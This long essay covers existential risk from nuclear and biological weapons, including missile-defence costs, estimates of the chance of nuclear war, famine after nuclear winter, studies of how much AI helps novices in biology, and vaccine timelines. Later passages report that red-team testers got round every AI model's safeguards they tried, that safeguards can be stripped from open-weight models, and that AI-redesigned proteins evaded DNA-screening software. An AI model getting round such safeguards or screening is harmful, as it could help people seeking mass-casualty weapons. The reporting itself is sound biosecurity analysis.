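The two fissile materials that can fuel a bomb, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, are hard to make. The useful isotope of uranium, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest and differs in mass by little more than 1%, so separating it takes an industrial plant. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so producers have to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

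The Manhattan Project's budget shows that the main difficulty in building the first atomic bombs was making the fissile material. More than 80% of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced it, and about 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the whole project at 0.4% of American GDP, and calls uranium the linchpin of atomic power because states that secured it could limit the spread of the weapon.

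Keeping bomb designs secret did much less to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than controlling fissile material. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb without classified information. Within about three years they had a design that experts judged credible, but they had no fissile material to build it with.

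At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that the four nuclear powers of the day might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb. In January 2026 there were nine, five more than in 1963: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). South Africa also built a few bombs, then dismantled them.

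Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, though, and his forecast was for a world in which that effort failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a partial ban that summer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most other states to do without the bomb and accept inspections. The low count is therefore stronger evidence that governments can slow the spread of a weapon that depends on a scarce material than that the spread would have been slow anyway. The count also leaves out countries such as Japan and Germany, which could probably build a bomb if they chose to.

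Enriching uranium has become cheaper. The early American plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers, covered huge sites and used as much electricity as a city. Gas centrifuges need a small fraction of the power and fit into buildings that inspectors can miss. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya never built a working plant, which suggests that designs and parts are not enough without a skilled industry.

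Laser enrichment, the line of research that Bostrom wanted to slow, could make plants smaller still, and so make a hidden plant harder to find. An American company, Global Laser Enrichment, ran a large demonstration in 2025 and hopes to open a commercial plant in Kentucky. A hidden plant would still need a supply of uranium, specialised equipment and trained staff, and would cost far more than the $50,000 that worried Cowen. The technology therefore threatens to put the bomb within reach of more governments, but not of five people working for a year.

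Even rich states struggle to build new nuclear missiles. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel, the new American intercontinental missile, will cost about 81% more than planned and is at least four years late. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed.

### Why interceptors cost more than warheads

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said that new missile defences must be "cost effective at the margin", meaning cheap enough that the other side has no incentive to build more missiles in reply (quoted in Costlow, *A Curious Criterion*, 2022). If adding a warhead costs less than stopping one, the attacker can always restore the threat.

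In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers gave attackers their greatest advantage by putting several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. Defences that intercept warheads near their targets must then deal with each one separately, along with any decoys. According to the encyclopedia article *Cost-exchange ratio*, this favoured offence so strongly that it ended the debate, and the comparison of costs helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to sign the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

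Defenders would like to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads. Golden Dome, the shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, is to include interceptors in orbit for this purpose. But these interceptors would circle the Earth rather than stay above a missile field, so at any moment nearly all of them would be too far away to hit a missile launched from it.

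Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, worked out how many a shield would need, using a method from 1990. The distance an interceptor can cover in time is its speed multiplied by the number of seconds between its release and the last useful moment to hit the missile. That distance, plus the radius of the launch area, gives a circle. The number of interceptors per missile is then the area of the Earth's surface they patrol divided by the area of the circle:

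N = M × A / (πr²), where r = v × (t − d) + p

The number of interceptors needed depends on how many missiles are launched together, the area patrolled, the interceptors' speed, the time until it is too late, the delay before release and the radius of the launch area. If North Korea launched four missiles that burn for 100 seconds, and interceptors flying at 4 kilometres a second set off after 30 seconds, each interceptor would have 70 seconds to reach a missile. It could travel about 280 kilometres in that time, so it could cover a circle of about 246,000 square kilometres. The band of the Earth the interceptors must patrol, as far north as North Korea's border, is about 348 million square kilometres. Dividing the patrolled area by that circle gives about 1,400 interceptors for each missile, or about 5,650 for four.

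| Target, with interceptors at 4 km/s and a 30-second delay | Interceptors | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hypothetical fast-burning North Korean missiles | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 missiles in China's densest silo field | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles, hit up to 100 seconds after burnout | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

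The Russian shield looks cheap only because Lair and colleagues gave the interceptors an extra 100 seconds, during which many of the warheads would leave their missiles. The yearly cost comes from replacing satellites, which last about five years in such low orbits. All three shields have only one interceptor for each missile. The prices assume that an interceptor costs $1.3 million, but the closest existing American equipment costs tens of millions.

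Nitze's test compares the cost of adding a missile with the cost of the extra defences needed to stop it. Each missile that China added to its densest field would require 248 more interceptors, costing about $1.1 billion in total. Sentinel, an unusually expensive missile, should cost somewhat over $200 million each. The defender would therefore pay roughly five times as much as the attacker, even on assumptions that favour the defender.

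An attacker could respond more cheaply than by building more missiles. Lair and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5% heavier. By their formula, if China's missiles burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the shield against that one field would need about 130,000 interceptors. An attacker could also shoot down some of the interceptors to open gaps in the constellation. A 1990 Livermore study put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favour of small anti-satellite rockets, although the ones that Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than the study assumed.

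Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller had concluded the opposite in 1990, that orbiting interceptors would pass Nitze's test. They assumed that the Soviet SS-18 took about 600 seconds to finish releasing its warheads. Lair and colleagues estimated that the missile burned for at most 264 seconds and released most of its warheads within another 100. Because the formula squares this time, an error of that size changes the result severalfold.

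The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes independent estimates for Congress, expects a missile defence system like Golden Dome to cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, about 60% of it for interceptors in space. The CBO's design has 7,800 of these interceptors and could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the system would probably still fail to stop an all-out attack.

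Today's missile defences are far smaller. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and later fielded 44 land-based interceptors, which the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) calls extremely limited against larger or more sophisticated attacks. The foundation blames governments of both parties for inconsistent priorities and funding. But *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) puts American spending on missile defence at more than $500 billion over some seven decades. In that time, no system has demonstrated that it can intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

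Missile defence works against conventional warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* notes that Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted 70% to 80% of the medium-range missiles that Iran fired in 2024. At that rate, 20 or 30 of every 100 missiles get through. With conventional warheads, they do damage that a country can repair, but with nuclear warheads they could destroy 20 or 30 cities. A nuclear shield has to meet a much higher standard because each missile it misses could destroy a city, and this would still be true if interceptors became cheap.

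### Arms control in late 2026

States have had more success limiting nuclear weapons by agreement than shooting them down. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and had fallen to 12,187 by January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The stock available for use grew by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, of which between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert. Nearly all the warheads on alert are American or Russian, which fits Sotos's count of two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more.

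New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November the two men met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their countries had said much the same in 2022, and they are not negotiating any limits. The treaty's end also stopped the official declarations that outsiders had used to check their estimates, so any new arms race will be harder to detect.

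### How people estimate the chance of nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the reasoning that applied to safe draws from Bostrom's urn, 81 years without a nuclear attack are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of attack as high as 3.6%. That limit is too loose to be very useful, and researchers have tried three ways to improve on it.

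One way to estimate the risk of nuclear war is to count near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, listed 13 incidents of near use between 1962 and 2002, or about one every three years. If each had a 1% chance of ending in a launch, the risk was about 0.3% a year. The 1% is a guess, and the annual risk is proportional to it. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that safeguards worked in these cases and that the world never came as close to nuclear war as people say.

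Other researchers break the path to war into steps. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, a rate of 6% a year. He put the chance that such an event grows into something like the Cuban missile crisis at one in three, the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this use leads to full-scale war at 10% to 50% as well. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war each year.

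In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a more detailed version called a fault tree, which sets out which failures must coincide for an accident to happen. They considered only the case in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire back. Their 90% interval for the annual probability ran from roughly 0.02% to 7%, a factor of several hundred. The method helps show which safeguards matter most, but it does not estimate the risk precisely, because the last steps depend on what a frightened leader would do in a few minutes, and there are no data on that.

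The third way is to ask professional forecasters or experts on the subject. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 1%. Over 21 years, these come to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. In 2019, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez averaged several kinds of estimate and arrived at 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia.

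Most of these central figures lie between 0.05% and about 1% a year. They are not independent, since forecasters read Hellman and everybody reads about Petrov, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. I would not be surprised if the true figure were outside this range, but a yearly risk of several per cent would be hard to reconcile with eight decades of peace between nuclear powers.

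 India and Pakistan did fight a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, and neither used one.

### Whether major war is declining

The chance of nuclear war depends partly on the chance of any major war. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war between large states has become much rarer since 1945, and he credited trade, democracy, international organisations and changing attitudes. If he is right, the risk of nuclear war may be falling, and estimates based on the past overstate it.

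Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb objected on statistical grounds in 2016. They studied wars over two thousand years and found that those killing at least ten million people came at irregular intervals, about a century apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, there is a 44% chance of seeing none in any given 81 years, so 81 years without one is no evidence that the risk has changed. Pinker replied that he had never claimed a great war was impossible or that the peace was sure to last.

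In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the calm since 1945 marks a real change in the pattern of war. Using the 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, he built models in which the rate of wars and the spread of their sizes stay constant. These models quite often produce stretches as calm as the decades after 1945, and they also produce stretches as violent as the years from 1914 to 1945. The calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

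That result does not refute Pinker, because a test that needs more than a century of extra data cannot detect a real but moderate improvement, and the causes he describes could already be at work. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård studied the whole range of war sizes, not mainly the largest, and found signs of a change for the better around 1950. By contrast, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024, although most of these are far too small to bear on Clauset's question.

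If Cowen is right, wars will keep getting rarer but deadlier as weapons improve. If they became half as frequent and four times as deadly, the expected number of deaths would double, while most decades would look more peaceful. No one can confirm this trend from the historical record, because there has been no major war since nuclear weapons were introduced. But the argument hardly depends on the trend. In Clauset's data, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare, so the few largest wars account for most of the deaths even if wars are not becoming rarer and deadlier.

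### What a nuclear war would leave

The blasts and fallout would kill people mainly in and around the countries at war, but famine could kill many more elsewhere. Soot from burning cities can block sunlight for years if it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Researchers call the resulting cold a nuclear winter.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues studied how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, estimated the effects on crops, fisheries and livestock, and assumed that international food trade would stop. With 5 million tonnes of soot, from a small war between India and Pakistan, about 255 million people would go without food by the end of the second year. With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, more than five billion people would,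 about three quarters of those in the study.

The least certain step in predictions of famine after a nuclear war is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from a regional war and found that little of the smoke would climb high enough to affect the climate much. Robock and others answered that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. The dispute is over how much fuel modern cities contain and how fiercely it would burn, which nobody can test at full scale. The famine figures also assume that governments do little to adapt, though they could kill livestock to save grain, ration food and plant hardier crops.

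Even if the worst of these results is right, it falls well short of extinction, because more than a billion people would still have food. If only one person in 800,000 survived, 10,000 people would be left, and they would not be spread evenly. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study refuges from such disasters, have identified Australia, New Zealand, Iceland and a few Pacific islands as places that could probably keep feeding themselves. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill people who live thousands of kilometres from any target and already grow their own food.

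Most researchers consider extinction from nuclear war much less likely than collapse. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.074% chance that they would cause extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over a century. These estimates cover little of the middle ground, where industry and states collapse and the survivors take centuries to recover, or never do. There is no historical case of a collapse on that scale.

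### How the nuclear record bears on the four premises

The history of nuclear weapons counts against Premise 1. Enrichment has become cheaper and more states have the bomb, but after 81 years it still takes a government to make one, and only two governments have enough to threaten civilisation. Premise 2 holds for interception, where attackers have kept a large cost advantage for 60 years, but not for prevention, which has provided much of the protection that interceptors could not. Inspectors can watch for enrichment plants because the plants are large and rare, so the same bottleneck that keeps the bomb expensive also makes it possible to police. A weapon without such a bottleneck would have neither protection.

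The record is too short to show whether premise 3 is true. If the chance of nuclear war is 1.1% a year, as Rodriguez estimates, the chance of avoiding one for two centuries is 11%. So if settlement takes that long, premise 3 is probably true of at least one nuclear war.

Premise 4 requires much more than that, because a war has to prevent expansion, not just postpone it. If we suppose that one nuclear war in ten permanently prevented expansion, the total hazard over the two centuries would be 0.22, and 80% of civilisations would avoid such a war. An empty sky requires that share to be nearer one in a thousand, so nuclear weapons could ruin many civilisations and still not explain it.

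## Engineered disease

Biology has no equivalent of the fissile material that governments control to police nuclear weapons. Microbes copy themselves, in the laboratory and then in their victims, and vaccine makers use much the same equipment as weapon makers would. Engineered disease is therefore the leading real candidate for the cheap and widely held weapon that premise 1 requires. Sotos had it in mind when he modelled how long civilisations last. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in thirty over a century, far above his figure for nuclear weapons.

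### Cheap DNA and scarce skill

The Human Genome Project finished reading a human genome in 2003, after 13 years and about $2.7 billion. By 2012 the price had dropped to a few thousand dollars. At least two companies have since come close to $100, though only at very high volumes, according to Future Timeline (2026). In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst who has tracked the cost of reading and writing DNA for more than two decades, describes a machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start a run.

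Writing DNA has become cheaper too, but less steadily. In the early 2000s a made-to-order gene cost several dollars per letter of DNA. In January 2026 the manufacturer Elegen (2026) advertised long pieces from 7 cents a letter, but competitors had been selling shorter ones at around that price since the late 2010s. Carlson warned on his blog, synthesis.cc (2022), that prices are a poor guide to costs because firms have often sold DNA for less than it cost to make. He has also seen no performance figures for a new synthesis machine since 2008.

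These prices are the closest thing to the data series Hanson asked for, and they partly support premise 1. But they cover only one ingredient, DNA. A gene of a thousand letters now costs about $70, or a few hours of a technician's wages, so most laboratories would hardly notice the saving if DNA became free.

Skilled people are still scarce. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for judgement that people pick up through laboratory work and find hard to write down, such as how to tell at a glance whether a dish of cells is healthy. An attacker would need several kinds of tacit knowledge, a working laboratory and colleagues who can keep a secret.

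Machines may take over some of this work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. People still built and stocked the laboratory and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations involved no living cells. Turner notes that the study does not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. The study does suggest that hands-on skill may not stay scarce.

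### Why large attacks have been rare

During the Second World War the Japanese army deliberately spread disease among Chinese civilians, killing at least thousands of people. No confirmed biological attack since 1945 has killed more than a handful. The largest in the United States, by a religious group in Oregon in 1984, made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Bostrom mentions, seemed much more dangerous. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, hundreds of millions of dollars, and a leader who preached that the end of the world was near. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but investigators have found nobody who fell ill. Its mass attacks killed nobody until it turned to nerve gas, which cannot spread from person to person as an infection can. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than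 a dozen people.

For a 2011 study, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo. They found that its strict hierarchy made it easy to launch weapons programmes but hard for anyone to judge whether they were working. The biological team was small and had the wrong experience. The cult could buy equipment but could not openly hire people who knew how to use it to make weapons.

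The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height in the 1980s, in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and produced working weapons in large quantities. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union ever used them in war. The programme's best-documented victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died after an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

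The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted so long partly because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Inspectors might not have helped much, since a biological weapons plant is far easier to disguise as a vaccine factory than a uranium enrichment plant is to disguise as anything else. Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Prevention did much to contain nuclear weapons, but it is weaker against biological ones.

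A large biological attack requires both the skill and the desire to carry it out. The cult wanted mass death but did not know how to cause it. The Soviet state had the knowledge but little reason to use it, because a contagious weapon could spread back to the country that released it and nuclear weapons already gave Moscow a deterrent. Most terrorists also have little reason to use disease, since they want something from the survivors and guns and explosives are more reliable.

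Occasionally one person has both the training and the will to attack. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a panel of the National Academies later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, the need for training reduces the number of possible attackers but does not ensure that everyone with the training is sane.

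The risk depends on how many people have the necessary skill. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to destroy civilisation, and that 30,000 people have the skill. The chance that at least one of them has both the skill and the motive is then about 3%. If three million people had the skill, the expected number with both would be three. These figures are invented, and trained biologists may be more or less likely than other people to have the motive, but the calculation suggests that a long period without attacks could end even if nobody became more malicious.

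As with nuclear attack, 81 years without a mass-casualty biological attack are compatible with an annual chance as high as 3.6%, so the record alone is not enough to tell how likely one is. Those years also include a time when far fewer people had the skills to carry one out than do now.

Premise 3 does not require malice. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers concentrate too much on deliberate misuse. Accidents have caused harm in both legitimate research and illegal weapons programmes, and AI is likely to lead more people to attempt more ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories on the margins of safety regulation. Many virologists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a preserved strain that escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. However, most laboratory accidents harm only a few people.

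### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

If a shortage of skilled people has protected the world, the effect of AI depends on whether it can teach the skill. Test scores suggest it can. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Researchers have begun running controlled experiments to find out whether such a model also helps beginners do more in an actual laboratory.

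In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a standard exercise with harmless bacteria, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The AI group tended to do better, but ten people are too few to show a difference reliably.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the others had only the internet. Their only training was in safety and, before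 the random split, in how to use AI models. They had to complete harmless tasks that together stand in for the steps of building a virus, which is close to the kind of test that the law of mad science requires.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the group without it. The AI group also tended to get further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

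This result did not support the expectation that AI would turn beginners into virologists, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also did not test what somebody could do alone, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, have since used the transcripts to re-examine one task that participants had to plan at a computer before doing it by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the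 success rate among them was 41% rather than 21%.

Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Their colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so attackers' inexperience is poor protection.

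AI helps much more with work that people do entirely on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan if they used AI.

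The institute also reports that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success. The institute has published few details of its laboratory studies, so it is hard to tell why the findings differ.

AI developers have become more worried over the same period. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make a weapon. By September 2026, Anthropic no longer described this as only a possibility. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that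 the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same two conclusions.

Existing weapons have never come close to ending a civilisation, so on this evidence AI widens access to the lesser danger first. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on a company's assessment of its own product, and the models improve every few months.

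Companies respond by filtering biology questions. Anthropic offers the general public Claude Fable 5.2 with biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for a less restricted version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In August 2026 the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate research, but it still barred fields such as virology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A week later, Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described a lapse in which the filters were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors.

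Filters can also fail against a determined user. The UK institute's testers have found a general way round the safeguards of every system they have tried. It took them ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, which is progress. But anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and the best of these models are only months behind the leading ones. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026)). If its suspicion was correct, trained people are also seeking AI's help with such weapons. No published trial has measured how much AI helps trained people in the laboratory.

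### How fast a vaccine has to be

Covid-19 is the best evidence of how fast defenders can move. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, about a month after the first known patients fell ill. The American company Moderna finished designing a vaccine two days later. A volunteer received the first trial dose on 16 March, and a British woman received the first dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial on 8 December, 332 days after the genome was published. By about the end of October 2021, half the world's population had received a dose, but fewer than one person in twenty in the poorest countries had. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of that year.

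Designing the vaccine was thus the quick part, and nearly all the time went on testing, manufacture and delivery. The virus, meanwhile, was doubling about every three days in several countries in March 2020. If nothing slows an epidemic, the time it takes to grow from n infections to N is

t = d × log₂(N / n)

where d is the doubling time. Going from 100 infections to eight billion takes about 26 doublings.

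| Doubling time | Time from 100 infections to 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 79 days |
| 6 days | 158 days |
| 12 days | 315 days |
| 24 days | 630 days |

Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so the final stages would be slower than the table shows. Even so, a vaccine on the Covid timetable would arrive far too late against an unchecked virus whose infections double every three days. For a vaccine to arrive in time after 332 days, people would have to slow the doubling time to about 13 days, or to about 25 days for half the world to get a dose first. During Covid they managed this for long periods by staying at home, at enormous cost.

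In 2021 governments and drug companies adopted a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would cut the necessary doubling time to about four days, though only for the first doses. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), Britain's Cabinet Office promises £100 million of public money, and up to £200 million in computing credits, access to models and technical help from OpenAI and Anthropic, to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments.

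Detecting an outbreak earlier gives health officials little extra time unless they already have a way to slow its spread. If they notice it when it is a hundred times smaller, they gain between six and seven doublings, or about 20 days for a virus whose cases double every three days. If they can slow the doubling time to 12 days, they gain about 80 days.

Even an unchecked pandemic would not necessarily reach everyone. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and recorded only about 50 Covid deaths by the end of 2021. Some of the islands that could feed themselves after a nuclear war could also shut out a disease if they noticed it in time. Killing enough people to stop a civilisation from functioning is easier than killing everyone, particularly if power and water workers refuse to go to work.

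### Defences that work against any germ

Clean air and good masks work against almost any pathogen that people breathe in, so governments can prepare them years ahead, whereas vaccine makers must first know which pathogen they are targeting. In 2022 a British and American team found that lamps emitting far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that appears to be safe for skin and eyes at low doses, reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. Achieving the same reduction with ventilation would require replacing the air 184 times an hour, compared with the five air changes an hour that American health officials recommend.

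There is less evidence that cleaner air prevents illness in ordinary buildings. A trial of an older kind of ultraviolet lamp in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found at best a modest fall in respiratory infections. People catch diseases in many places, and cleaning the air in one does little to prevent infection in the others.

Reusable respirators are more certain to help a person who wears one properly. They cost around $30 each, so supplying 100 million essential workers would cost $3 billion. The International Monetary Fund put the output lost to Covid through 2024 at $13.8 trillion, more than 4,000 times as much, so cost would be a poor reason for failing to provide them. Yet in early 2020 the American stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

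Cheaper DNA sequencing helps defenders detect new diseases. Most wastewater monitoring searches sewage for diseases that officials already know about. A newer approach, which SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory uses at sites across the United States, reads all the genetic material in a sample and looks for anything that is quickly becoming more common or shows signs of engineering. Human viruses make up a minute share of the genetic material in sewage, so the method needs a huge amount of sequencing and would have been far too expensive 20 years ago. It would be especially useful against an infection that spreads for a long time before making people ill, as HIV did for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

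Companies that sell DNA can also refuse a dangerous order. Many of the largest have checked orders and customers since 2009 through a voluntary group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from firms that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the rules. Most countries leave screening to the firms, and those that pay for checks have to compete with others that don't.

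AI is also making screening harder. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign proteins so that screening software often missed them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Developers of specialised biology models sometimes hold back details to limit misuse, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) sets out a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct those models anyway. If they can, withholding a model will only delay others from getting it.

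### Mirror life

Biologists have also tried to leave a technology undeveloped, which Bostrom thought very hard to do in general. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It is still hypothetical, but work on mirror molecules was heading towards one.

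In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check recognise their hosts the same way. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape both and spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support such work. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells, and one of them, the biochemist Kate Adamala, abandoned her project.

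The warning about mirror life persuaded many researchers. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how the international scientific community took up the subject, and conferences in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Some scientists want an outright ban or tight restrictions (Cara 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

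Researchers find it harder to agree on where to stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists do not want a rule about mirror bacteria to block work on them. Some researchers would forbid only making the finished organism, while others would also forbid making a mirror version of the machinery with which cells build proteins.

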